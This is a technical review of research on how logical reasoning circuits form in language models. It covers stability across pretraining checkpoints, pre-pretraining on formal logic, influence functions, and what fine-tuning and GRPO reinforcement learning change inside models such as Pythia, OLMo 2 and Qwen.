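*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges and colleagues, reports that Pythia's algorithm for choosing "Mary" over "John" stayed the same once it had formed, which seems at first to conflict with Xu. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others pass that information on, and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. The researchers used path patching to measure how much of the total effect passed through each of these connections at successive checkpoints. The share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last group, with no dramatic shifts.

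Yet individual heads changed here too. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, though the model kept choosing the right name.

The two findings are compatible because an algorithm is a set of roles, and Xu recorded which heads filled one of them. The redundancy Singh and colleagues found would let one head fade while others took over, and the OLMoE head that changed function is an example of turnover within one mechanism. Yao and colleagues' work on verbs also fits, since they saw the same pattern of stable neurons and shifting heads in most of the ten training runs of Pythia-410M.

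The evidence for stability is limited. Tigges and colleagues looked for the finished model's algorithm at earlier checkpoints, and a share of 50 per cent means the model could also have been using other algorithms. They tested algorithmic stability in detail only for the task with names, and they warn that harder tasks with more possible solutions may behave differently. Logic is a plausible example, since small transformers have learned to solve logic problems by merging rules, applying them in sequence or checking every row of a truth table.

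Large changes can also happen at the end of pretraining. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracks the circuit for the same kind of name task in the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The circuit's necessity score was between 50 and 70 per cent from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage. Developers then trained the model on about 51 billion tokens of selected data with a falling learning rate, and the score dropped to between 9 and 13 per cent. Accuracy on addition rose from 2 to 37 per cent in the same phase.

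### From copying to looking up a rule

When a prompt expresses the same thing in different words, a model has to match by meaning, which literal copying can't do. For example, it has to recognize that a surgeon is a doctor to apply the rule "if someone is a doctor, they have a degree". *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a simple form of such matching. Its prompts label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for sentences about food and "bar" for praise, and end with an unlabelled sentence about a steak. In the trained models it examines, middle-layer heads write each sentence's class into the position of its label. Later heads attend to positions that hold the final sentence's class and copy the label there.

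When these heads have nothing to retrieve, their attention weights must still add up to one, so they put the weight on the first token of the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. Xu found that it took 264 billion training tokens for half of all heads in OLMo-1B to do this, and 419 billion in OLMoE, more than ten times as long as the first few induction heads took to form.

Gao and Gao tested when these abilities appear in two OLMo 2 models, using prompts in which each label occurs either twice or only once:

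| Ability | One billion parameters | Seven billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | By 21 billion tokens | By 42 billion tokens |
| Usually giving no label when none repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion | By 42 billion |
| Preferring the label of the matching class when none repeats | Never, in 4 trillion | By 630 billion |

The first entry in each column is the earliest checkpoint tested. The last date is rough, because the larger model was only 67 per cent accurate at that point and each measurement used 30 prompts. But the gap between copying and matching by class is large, and the smaller model never closed it. The date for this kind of lookup evidently depends on model size, unlike the date for induction heads.

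Logic problems written with letters don't need matching by meaning, so their circuits could form earlier. When Gemma-2-9B looks for the rule that concludes C, its rule-locating heads attend from the C in the question to the C in the rule, which is an earlier copy of the same token. An induction head would attend to the token after that copy, so induction heads may not be the right components to look for. Following A → B forwards from A does fit the induction pattern, but Xu's induction screen alone would probably miss the heads that find rules by their conclusions.

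GPT-2 Medium's syllogism circuit needs heads that detect the repeated middle term and heads that suppress it. Tigges and colleagues found that heads suppressing repeated names form in Pythia models roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens into training, though the speed varies between models. All the components of this simple circuit may therefore exist within the first few per cent of training, but this doesn't show that the model has connected them for syllogisms by then.

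Applying several rules evidently takes more than induction heads. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model performed clearly above chance on ordering puzzles only at the final checkpoint, long after induction heads had formed, although some of its early failures were probably due to answer format. In a small model trained only on neighbouring pairs, match-and-copy heads also failed on transitive inference, and format wasn't the problem there. No one has established when the parts most specific to logic form, such as the heads in Gemma-2-27B that respond to "and" and "or", or whatever combines two truth values.

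### The missing checkpoint study

No study appears to have followed a complete propositional or syllogistic circuit through pretraining. Work on finished models is also scarce. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues knew of only one earlier mechanistic study of propositional logic. The closest studies of training checkpoints cover names, verbs and labels. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) follows layers of OLMo 3 only through supervised training on reasoning, which comes after pretraining.

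Researchers could run a first version now with Pythia-410M. The finished model completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" correctly 99 per cent of the time when the terms are letters, and checkpoints exist for ten training runs with different seeds. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) provides a template because it used activation patching to study sentence structure at six Pythia checkpoints. Five of those checkpoints fall within the first 21 billion tokens, and the sixth is at 300 billion. A study of logic would need several in between, because deduction may well develop later than grammar.

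The problems would have to separate inference from suppressing a repeated letter. One way is to add an irrelevant premise:

- All A are B. All D are E. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

Suppressing B doesn't help a model choose between C and E, because neither letter is repeated. If the order of the premises varies, the model has to connect them through B to prefer C consistently. A second set of problems could replace "All B are C" with "Some B are C", so that C no longer follows. If accuracy on the original problems rose thousands of training steps before accuracy on these two sets, the early rise would reflect suppression.

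At each checkpoint, the researchers should search all the heads again rather than track the ones found in the finished model. They would use path patching to test whether the heads that detect the repeated B influence the heads that suppress it, and whether information about C reaches the end of the prompt. At the earliest checkpoints, when the model would still be guessing, they would test the heads separately on simpler tasks, such as repeated random tokens. This would show whether the parts form late, or form early but remain unconnected.

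To find out which part limited the model, researchers could copy one group of heads from a later checkpoint into an earlier one, as Dahiya and Blondin did for names. If the later suppression heads alone let the earlier model solve the problems, then its own suppression heads were the limiting part. If no single group helped but several together did, the model was probably missing more than one part or the connections between them. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the later heads may need information in a form that the earlier model doesn't yet produce.

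The propositional version needs a stronger model with public checkpoints, perhaps the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The fully trained model would first have to solve Hong and colleagues' two-rule problems reliably. Researchers could then make three separate changes to the prompt: ask about the other conclusion, reverse the truth values of A and B, or replace "or" with "and". For each change, they would look for the first checkpoint at which patching a small set of heads shifts the answer as predicted. If finding the right rule mainly reuses early matching heads, the model should learn that step first. If it responded to the truth values and the operator only hundreds of billions of tokens later, researchers could infer very little about when it learned logic from when the copying heads formed.

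## How training on formal logic changes later learning

Checkpoints can show when an ability appears, but not which part of the training data produced it. A model trains on encyclopaedias, web forums and computer code over the same period, and it could have learned to follow rules from any of them. The most direct test is to train two models whose data differs only in whether it includes formal proofs. A difference between the models that appears consistently across repeated runs must come from the proofs.

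If adding proofs to the training data gives a model an ability, then proofs can produce that ability, but ordinary models may acquire it from other text. To test whether ordinary models need proof-like text, researchers would have to remove it from an ordinary corpus, which is hard because informal arguments appear throughout.

### Logic first, then text

*Logic Before Language*, by Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, is an experiment of the first kind. The researchers trained a small model first on formal derivations alone, then on ordinary text. The extra first stage is called pre-pretraining.

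They started with 247 rule schemata, which are templates for the premises and conclusion of an inference. Of these, 49 come from propositional logic, 77 cover arguments about categories (such as syllogisms), and 121 come from first-order logic.

A program builds each derivation backwards from a goal, such as "Q or P". It finds a schema with a matching conclusion, in this case one that infers "Q or P" from G → Q, F → P and "G or F". It replaces the goal with these three formulas, then picks one of them to replace in the same way, making up to ten replacements in all. The formulas left at the end become the premises, and the replacements in reverse order form a proof. The program also makes five variants of each proof with different symbols. In training, the model receives the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and must write the next step.

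Some of these proofs are much longer than they need to be. In one published sample, the premises are A and "L and (not B or C)", and the goal is "A and (B → C)". Three steps are enough: extract "not B or C", rewrite it as B → C, and join it to A. The sample takes ten steps, and the first six rewrite the second premise in other forms and then change it back. The number of steps therefore overstates how much inference the model has to do.

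After training the model on 2.6 billion tokens of logic, the researchers discarded the token vectors and the output layer, which were specific to logical symbols. They kept the other 220 million parameters and added new vectors for ordinary text, which brought the total to 254 million. They then trained the whole model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Three comparison models had the same architecture and were trained on the same text. One started from random weights, one was first trained on strings of matching brackets, and one was first trained to sort lists, merge them and remove duplicates.

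| First stage | Final perplexity | Mean accuracy on 17 tasks | Share of that accuracy lost after removing 40% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Brackets | 11.07 | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| Lists | 11.09 | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Logic | 11.07 | 87.4% | 14.4% |

The model trained first on logic predicted text no better than the one trained first on brackets, and all four models did about equally well on a standard grammar test. The logic model had an advantage only on the 17 tasks. The paper reports that it reached 80 per cent on these with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model that started from random weights. But the model that started from random weights finished at 77.3 per cent, so it either passed 80 per cent and fell back or never reached it. If it never reached it, the difference could be larger than 36 billion tokens.

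The tasks are mostly linguistic, such as turning "run" into "running" or working out who "she" refers to. Only two, with six questions each, come close to logic. In one of them, the model reads that Ravi arrived after Mina but before Joel, and has to judge the claim that Joel arrived before Mina. The study therefore measures how learning logic affects language learning, and can't show when logical ability appears. The researchers say they didn't test reasoning in natural language.

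The 17-task average is also fragile. One task has a single question, and if every task counts equally, that question can change the average by 5.9 percentage points, compared with a total gap of 7.1 points between logic and brackets. The researchers also kept only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage reached 80 per cent, so a task that only the randomly initialised model learned would be excluded. The gain on word forms is more convincing, because it is based on 344 questions and the logic model scored at least 5.5 points higher than the next-best model.

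The models learned the 14 tasks in a similar order whether or not they had trained on formal logic first (rank correlation 0.80).

### Changes inside the model

The researchers used CKA to compare the layers within each model. In the logic model, the layers formed clearer groups, with higher similarity within groups than between them. Its middle layers differed most from those of the randomly initialised model. During text training, RankMe rose and then fell in all four models. In the later phase it was lowest in the logic model, which means that model's activations were concentrated in fewer directions. The stable rank of the weights had also kept falling throughout the logic stage, whereas it levelled off early in training on brackets and lists.

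These measures don't reveal what the directions encode, so the pruning test is more informative. The researchers removed the weights with the lowest scores on

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2$$

where $W_{ij}$ is a weight and $X_j$ is the list of values that its input takes across many tokens. A small weight can still score highly if its input is strong. With a third of its weights gone, the logic model was about as accurate as the intact model without a symbolic stage. That comparison flatters it, because it started ten points ahead, but it also lost the smallest share of its own accuracy.

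The paper links this robustness to the lower rank. This is plausible, since a model that uses fewer directions may need fewer of its weights. But the comparison covers only four models, and the list model doesn't fit well. Its attention weights also had a lower stable rank than random ones when text training began, yet pruning harmed it most.

### Brackets and lists as controls

The bracket control comes from *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, in which Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings where every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. In one version the pairs nest, as in ([{}]), and in another they may cross, as in ([{])}. A one-billion-parameter model trained first on the crossing version needed 33 per cent fewer tokens in total to predict text as well as a model trained only on text.

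*Logic Before Language* gave every model about the same token budget, which may have left the controls badly overtrained. A smaller model did best after about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets, and further bracket training made it worse at predicting text. The bracket model in *Logic Before Language* had 2.6 billion tokens, over 80 times as many. For list tasks, *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found that 2 to 4 million tokens were enough to help, and used at most 20 million in its main experiments on large corpora. The list model in *Logic Before Language* had 2.75 billion.

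The conditions also differed in learning rate, which was twice as high for logic, and in example length. Logic examples could be up to 2,048 tokens long, the same as the later stretches of text, while the control examples stopped at 128. Some of logic's advantage could therefore come from practice at attending over long distances.

The earlier studies did more to rule out trivial explanations. Hu and colleagues found that training on random strings made later text prediction worse. They also tested strings that had the same frequencies of single brackets, pairs and triples as the real ones but didn't follow the bracket rule. These helped less than the real strings, so the rule itself matters in addition to exposure to symbols.

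They also tested whether the model reused attention heads from bracket training when processing English. After bracket training, they selected the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets. Once the model had learned English, they ablated the other half. The model did better with the selected heads than with a random half or with the rejected ones. This is decent evidence that heads formed on brackets later help the model process language.

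Jiang and colleagues found that what transfers can be quite specific. They trained two-layer models to remove duplicates from lists, and then on new tasks. These are average accuracies over ten seeds:

| Weights kept from the first stage | Recalling the value paired with a key | Sorting | Addition with digits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 83% | 76% |
| All | 19% | 94% | 45% |
| Attention only | 89% | 98% | 54% |

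Keeping only the attention layers helped recall a lot, but keeping the MLPs as well removed most of the benefit. Both kinds of transfer hurt performance on reversed addition. In larger models, keeping only the MLPs worked better for ordinary language, and keeping only the attention layers worked better for pure code.

Small differences between single runs are weak evidence, however. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the bracket experiment in six languages with three seeds for each setup. Across the 48 setups with their smallest models, brackets helped in all three runs in 20, hurt in all three in 6, and gave mixed results in 22. English was the most reliable, with gains in all three runs in 7 of 8 setups. *Logic Before Language* reports only one full run per condition. It also reports nearly identical patterns of layer similarity across three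 seeds trained for 10 billion tokens, but that similarity doesn't show how much the task scores vary.

It's also unclear how well the benefit lasts with more training. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the gains from synthetic data shrank as natural text increased. Even when natural text was scarcest, at 100 million distinct tokens, repeating it several times beat every synthetic curriculum tested. But the logic model's lead on the 17 tasks lasted through 100 billion tokens. The obvious next step is to repeat that run with several seeds and a bracket control at its best dose.

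### Logic after language

Researchers can also reverse the order and train models on logic after language. In 2024, Morishita and colleagues, whom *Logic Before Language* cites, published a synthetic logic corpus for improving language models' reasoning. This order is more practical because it doesn't require pretraining a model again, but the results are harder to interpret. A pretrained model may already have heads that find and copy rules, so the extra training might build a new ability or only train the model to use an existing one.

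Hsiao and Dutta's fine-tuning produced uneven gains, and Lazić and colleagues' Gemma model learned slowly with unfamiliar tokens. Both results are consistent with the idea that logic training draws on what a model has already learned from ordinary text.

Researchers could test whether pretraining helps a model learn formal logic by training an early and a late checkpoint of one model on the same logic corpus. If the late checkpoint needed far fewer examples, the pretraining between the two checkpoints must have supplied something useful. Testing both for induction heads and rule-locating heads would help identify what that was.

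### Tracing answers back to documents

Another approach starts from a finished model's answers and looks for the training documents behind them. The exact method would be to delete one document, train the model again and see how the answer changes, but this is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model's weights $\theta$:

$$I(x)=-\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(x,\theta)$$

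Here $f$ is the log probability of the answer, $\ell$ is the model's loss on document $x$, and $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely. The inverse of $H$ gives more influence to directions in which the weights can change with little effect on the training loss.

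Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The models wrote out their steps for the mathematical questions, which involved short arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations.

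The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7 per cent and zero, although the wider sample contained some of the intermediate answers. The influential documents for these questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem instead. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included one with the slope formula, in mathematics or code.

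A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did control questions that looked mathematical but needed no reasoning. This suggests the models had learned a procedure from many examples, although similar formatting explains some of the overlap.

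The estimates have some experimental support. When Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and retrained it, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. They didn't repeat the experiment for pretraining. Their 5 million documents are also only a sample, so the models could in principle depend on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant.

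The method covered only the MLP weights and treated attention as fixed, which is a bigger problem for logic. In the circuits that Hong and colleagues traced, attention heads find the rule and the fact, so this method would miss much of the influence of any document that helped form those heads. The study makes it more plausible that models learn inference from worked examples in ordinary text, but it tested only mathematics.

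### Why logic might help

If the logic model's advantage is real, the simplest explanation is that logic training leaves the weights at a better scale for learning. Jiang and colleagues tested this explanation on their own tasks by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. Accuracy dropped dramatically, so a better scale can't explain the gains on those tasks. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the gains by directly encouraging sharper attention. However, these tests used tiny models and no logical derivations.

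Another possibility is that derivations teach variable binding, which means tracking what each symbol stands for and putting the right one in the right place. The variants with different symbols should encourage this, because the model can't rely on any particular letter. Working out who "she" refers to requires similar tracking. Heads that detect repeated symbols might still partly work after the switch to new token vectors, since a random vector still matches itself better than most others. With such heads in place, the model would have less to learn, as in Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments. This seems the most promising explanation, but testing it would require the kind of ablation that Hu and colleagues did for brackets.

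Logic training might also act as regularisation, steering the model towards simpler solutions that use fewer directions. We would then expect the low rank and the tolerance to pruning, but both are also consistent with variable binding, so we can't use them to choose between the two explanations.

None of these explanations requires the rules to be valid. Researchers could test whether validity matters by training another model on derivations that consistently use invalid rules, such as inferring P from P → Q and Q, while keeping the symbols, derivation lengths and need for binding the same. If this model learned language just as quickly, the benefit would have little to do with logic itself. Testing both models on deduction problems at every checkpoint would then show whether valid rules still make logical ability appear earlier.

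## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change

If a model solves more logic problems after post-training, the training may have built a new reasoning mechanism or made the model use an existing one more often. Suppose a pretrained model properly chains A → B and B → C in 5 attempts out of 100 and guesses in the rest. If post-training raises this to 90, the improvement is large, but the model could already do the inference before post-training.

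One way to look for a rarely used ability is to allow many attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a probability $p = 0.05$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that pretrained models match or beat their reinforcement-learned versions on this measure when the number of attempts, $k$, is large. This favours the hypothesis that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce. Yuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning combines existing skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues saw both patterns on different problems.

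Measuring whether a model gets at least one of several attempts right works badly for true/false logic questions, because a model that guesses will succeed at least once in four attempts 94 per cent of the time. Researchers would have to check the model's proofs as well as its answers.

### How the two methods update a model

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply problems $x$ with worked solutions $y$ and adjust the weights to increase

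$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ when given $x$. This makes every token of the solution more likely, even if the model would never have written that solution itself.

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own solutions and a program checks the final answer. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its score relative to the group is

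$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem. GRPO therefore has to start from problems the model occasionally gets right, although thousands of updates could still change the model a great deal.

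### Choosing between known methods

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. Their problems used arithmetic with 11 numbers, written as arbitrary symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result of applying a list of operations to a starting number. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the result, and each method suited one kind of problem.

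They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on solutions that used one method or a random mixture of both, then applied GRPO to longer problems:

| Methods in the worked solutions | After fine-tuning (2–5 operations) | After GRPO (6–9 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backwards only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Both | About 80% | At least 95% |

The model that could use both methods learned to match the method to the problem, and this accounted for most of its improvement. It also made fewer mistakes within each method. The other two models each improved only on the kind of problem that suited its method, and no new method appeared.

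This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve results a lot just by selecting among methods a model already has, but weaker evidence that it can't create new ones. The models had trained on the same 2,000 or so worked solutions 20 times. The one-method models therefore probably rarely tried anything else, so GRPO had few attempts at other methods to reward. The two methods have counterparts in logic, where a model can reason forwards from the facts or backwards from the query, but the study didn't test deduction.

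### How pretraining limits the gains in chess

If reinforcement learning depends on what a model can already do, the pretrained checkpoint should predict the result. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tests this with chess. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied GRPO to puzzles with one best move at each step. They summarise the results for puzzles of intermediate difficulty as

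$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $R$ is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ is the computation used for reinforcement learning. The first term is the performance at a reference amount of computation, $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the second is the gain from using more. If $g$ is 0.05, using ten times as much computation raises $R$ by five percentage points.

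Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and performance ranged from −0.93 to −0.99 and was strongest at the largest amounts of computation. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. The formula covers only the period before performance levels off. A similar pattern appeared in mathematics across OLMo 2 checkpoints trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. In Qi and colleagues' *EvoLM*, however, the benefit of more pretraining for mathematics diminished well within that range.

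In the chess study, reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves. This helps explain why the larger models solved more puzzles at the first attempt but hardly any more when given 16 attempts.

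The hard puzzles don't fit either hypothesis neatly. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random player picks each one about 3 per cent of the time, so a move to which the model gave a probability below 5 per cent may have been little more than a guess. The model could find such a move by luck during training, but these were separate test puzzles, so something in the model must have become better at recognising good moves. That could be a new mechanism or an improved old one, and we can't tell which from move probabilities alone.

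The chess result suggests that, for logic too, an early checkpoint would gain less than a late one from the same reinforcement learning. But overall pretraining loss may not predict the gain as well as it does in chess, where the pretraining data and the puzzles concern the same game. A language model's loss depends mostly on text that has nothing to do with deduction.

### Features during training on tic-tac-toe

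Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked inside models during reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to write out their reasoning and then choose a move in tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can compute the best move in each. The accuracy of the strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 8 to 72 per cent. When training included no rotated or reflected versions of the test positions, the model was about as accurate on new positions as on familiar ones, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

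Nagar and Tan trained probes on activations from a middle layer before and after GRPO. They also mapped the layer-12 activations in two dimensions and measured how well each property separated the positions along the map's main axis, using a score that compares variation between groups with variation within them.

| Property of the position | Probe AUROC, before → after | Separation score, before → after |
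|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 → 1.00 | 5,285 → 316 |
| Early, middle or late game | 1.00 → 1.00 | 274 → 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as a forced block | 0.69 → 0.68 | 82 → 194 |
| Rotations and reflections of the same board | 0.70 → 0.70 | 26 → 12 |

Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning changes which features dominate the middle of the network without adding or removing information about these concepts. The probe results support the claim about information. The claim about dominant features is less certain because t-SNE, the method used to map the activations, can distort distances. When they measured the main direction of the raw activations instead, the share of variation explained by whose turn it was fell from 15 to 6 per cent, but the share explained by the stage of the game stayed near 20 per cent. The apparent rise in the importance of game stage may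 therefore be a distortion produced by t-SNE.

The features that changed may also contribute little to the better play. Adding or subtracting the "whose turn" direction never switched the model's answer to a move for the other player. Patching in the residual stream from another board at the answer position had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21. At layer 25 of 28, it made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the activation came from an unrelated board. But the activation may already contain the chosen move by that layer, so this doesn't show where the model computed it.

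Nagar and Tan recorded activations at only 11 of the 28 layers, every 300 training steps, and only at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its reasoning. If training taught the model to work out threats in writing, these probes would miss the change. Nagar and Tan tested only seven properties, so the model could also have learned something they didn't look for. They didn't repeat the runs with other random seeds, and the shift between features was clear only in the largest model.

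### Attention heads that become active

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report that new attention heads join the circuits for mathematics after post-training, which looks like the opposite result. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components affects the output, kept the 5,000 strongest, and filtered these again. They call a head "emergent" if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's.

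In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning added many attention heads, about half of them within 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. GRPO added fewer, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated. The contrast was less clear in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO also added many heads after step 500.

The term "emergent" may overstate how new these heads are. Every head exists before post-training, and a head counts as emergent even if its importance only rises from just below the cutoff to just above it. A bigger problem is that the prompts contrast the trained model's typical opening, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the original model's more formal one, so some of the heads may control the style of the answer rather than the reasoning.

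Park and colleagues tested whether the attention heads matter by setting the outputs of 5 to 10 of them to zero in two models that developers had fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions.

| Model and ablated heads | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, none | 30.0% | 26.6% | 66.2% |
| 1.5 billion, emergent heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 59.0% |
| 1.5 billion, heads found only in the original's circuit | 30.0% | 23.3% | 53.0% |
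| 7 billion parameters, none | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.9% |
| 7 billion, emergent heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 78.3% |
| 7 billion, heads found only in the original's circuit | 53.3% | 43.3% | 83.1% |

These results only weakly support the existence of specialised reasoning heads. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop on the 2024 papers amounts to one problem. On AMC, removing the old heads lowered the smaller model's score more than removing the emergent ones. The larger model scored higher on AIME without its emergent heads. In a pilot test with mean ablation, removing either group of heads lowered the smaller model's AMC score from about 60 to about 50 per cent.

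Park and colleagues found that after post-training, models solved some problems they had previously failed but failed others they used to solve. With supervised fine-tuning, the new failures outnumbered the new successes. On one problem, the fine-tuned model correctly reached 540, but its output then questioned the calculation and went on to a wrong answer. GRPO produced better-organised solutions but more arithmetic errors. A model trained to write long deductions could plausibly get an easy one-rule problem wrong in the same way, though these examples all come from mathematics.

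*Thinking Sparks!* and the tic-tac-toe study are compatible, because a model can start using more attention heads without any change in what a probe can read at the end of the prompt. Neither study shows that post-training created an operation the pretrained model couldn't perform.

### Written reasoning that grows and then shrinks

Reinforcement learning may also move some reasoning from the written steps into the model's layers. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) tracked the length of models' reasoning as the models trained on programming, school mathematics and question answering. The reasoning first got longer with little improvement in accuracy, then accuracy rose, and finally the reasoning became shorter while accuracy levelled off. They report that the trained models kept their performance even without written reasoning.

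This would fit Vompa and Tammet's finding, from work with Horn rules, that written chains of reasoning can teach small models to answer directly. But the new study provides little evidence about logic. Its "logical" questions come from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge that a model can learn to answer without chaining any rules. Singh and colleagues say the same curve appeared in all three areas, but they give the results only as graphs, and the main graph combines several models and tasks. The models named in the results also don't fully match those in the description of the experiment.

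The share of correct reasoning fell as the share of correct answers rose. The researchers counted reasoning as correct only if it skipped no steps, so the fall could mean that the models took shortcuts or that they did the missing steps internally. Performance on the other kinds of task also began to fall when the reasoning started to shorten, which is a reason to doubt that the models were acquiring a general skill. A proper test for logic would remove the written steps at each checkpoint and measure accuracy on unfamiliar chains of different depths.

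### Fine-tuning on proofs

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,700 deduction problems with proofs, written either in ordinary English or in one of three symbolic styles. They call their set of tests FineLogic.

Training on English proofs generally gave the best accuracy. On FLD, a collection of synthetic problems whose statements can be true, false or undetermined, Llama improved from 32 to 67 per cent and Qwen from 47 to 71 per cent. Llama's original score was below the 45 per cent it would have got by always answering "true". On Multi-LogiEval, a benchmark not used in training, Llama rose from 41 to 71 per cent with English proofs but only to 51–60 per cent with symbolic ones. English probably works better because it is closer to the pretraining text, which suggests that the models were reusing existing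 skills. Accuracy on FLD fell by about ten percentage points when proofs were longer than those in training.

Zhou and colleagues then checked every step of each proof. A step is valid if it follows from its premises, relevant if a later step uses its conclusion, and atomic if it applies only one rule. The table gives the share of answers in which all the steps passed. Answers in the structured symbolic style define their symbols and translate the problem before starting the proof.

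| Model and training | All valid | All relevant | All atomic | Next-step probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| Llama, English proofs | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% | 51.5% |
| Llama, structured symbolic proofs | 35.0% | 15.4% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen, original | 10.1% | 35.1% | 2.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen, English proofs | 27.6% | 5.4% | 8.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen, structured symbolic proofs | 35.3% | 9.1% | 19.8% | 43.3% |

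(The original models saw solved examples in the prompt for the proof tests.)

Fine-tuning made the steps much more reliable, and symbolic proofs were best at teaching the models to apply one rule at a time. But both styles led to more unused steps. Like whole-chain accuracy, these scores exaggerate the change in individual steps. Llama's share of proofs with every step valid rose from 4.5 to 40.9 per cent. If every proof had ten steps and errors were independent, the share of valid steps would have risen only from 73 to 91 per cent. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether steps were valid and whether they applied one rule at a time. It was over 98 per cent accurate on 200 steps that people had checked, but even a 2 per cent error rate on valid steps would make it reject about a quarter of fully valid fifteen-step proofs.

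The next-step probe tests whether the last layer's activations distinguish steps that the model could take now from steps that don't yet follow. Fine-tuning improved the results substantially for Llama with English proofs but hardly changed them for Qwen, although Qwen's accuracy on FLD rose by 24 percentage points. A second probe tested whether the models could tell necessary facts from redundant ones. Most scores improved but stayed below 19 per cent. A third probe tested how early in a proof the final answer became readable. In the original models, this happened 8 to 9 steps before the end, and fine-tuning never made the answer readable as much as two steps earlier. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly improves how models write out their steps, not their ability to foresee the answer.

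With 100 test problems per probe, most of the differences are small enough to be noise. Llama's gain on the next-step probe is large enough to suggest that English proofs changed what the model represents as well as what it writes. Qwen's results fit the second hypothesis better, because its answers improved while the information in its activations stayed about the same. OLMo 2's improvement on negated statements after supervised fine-tuning is similar.

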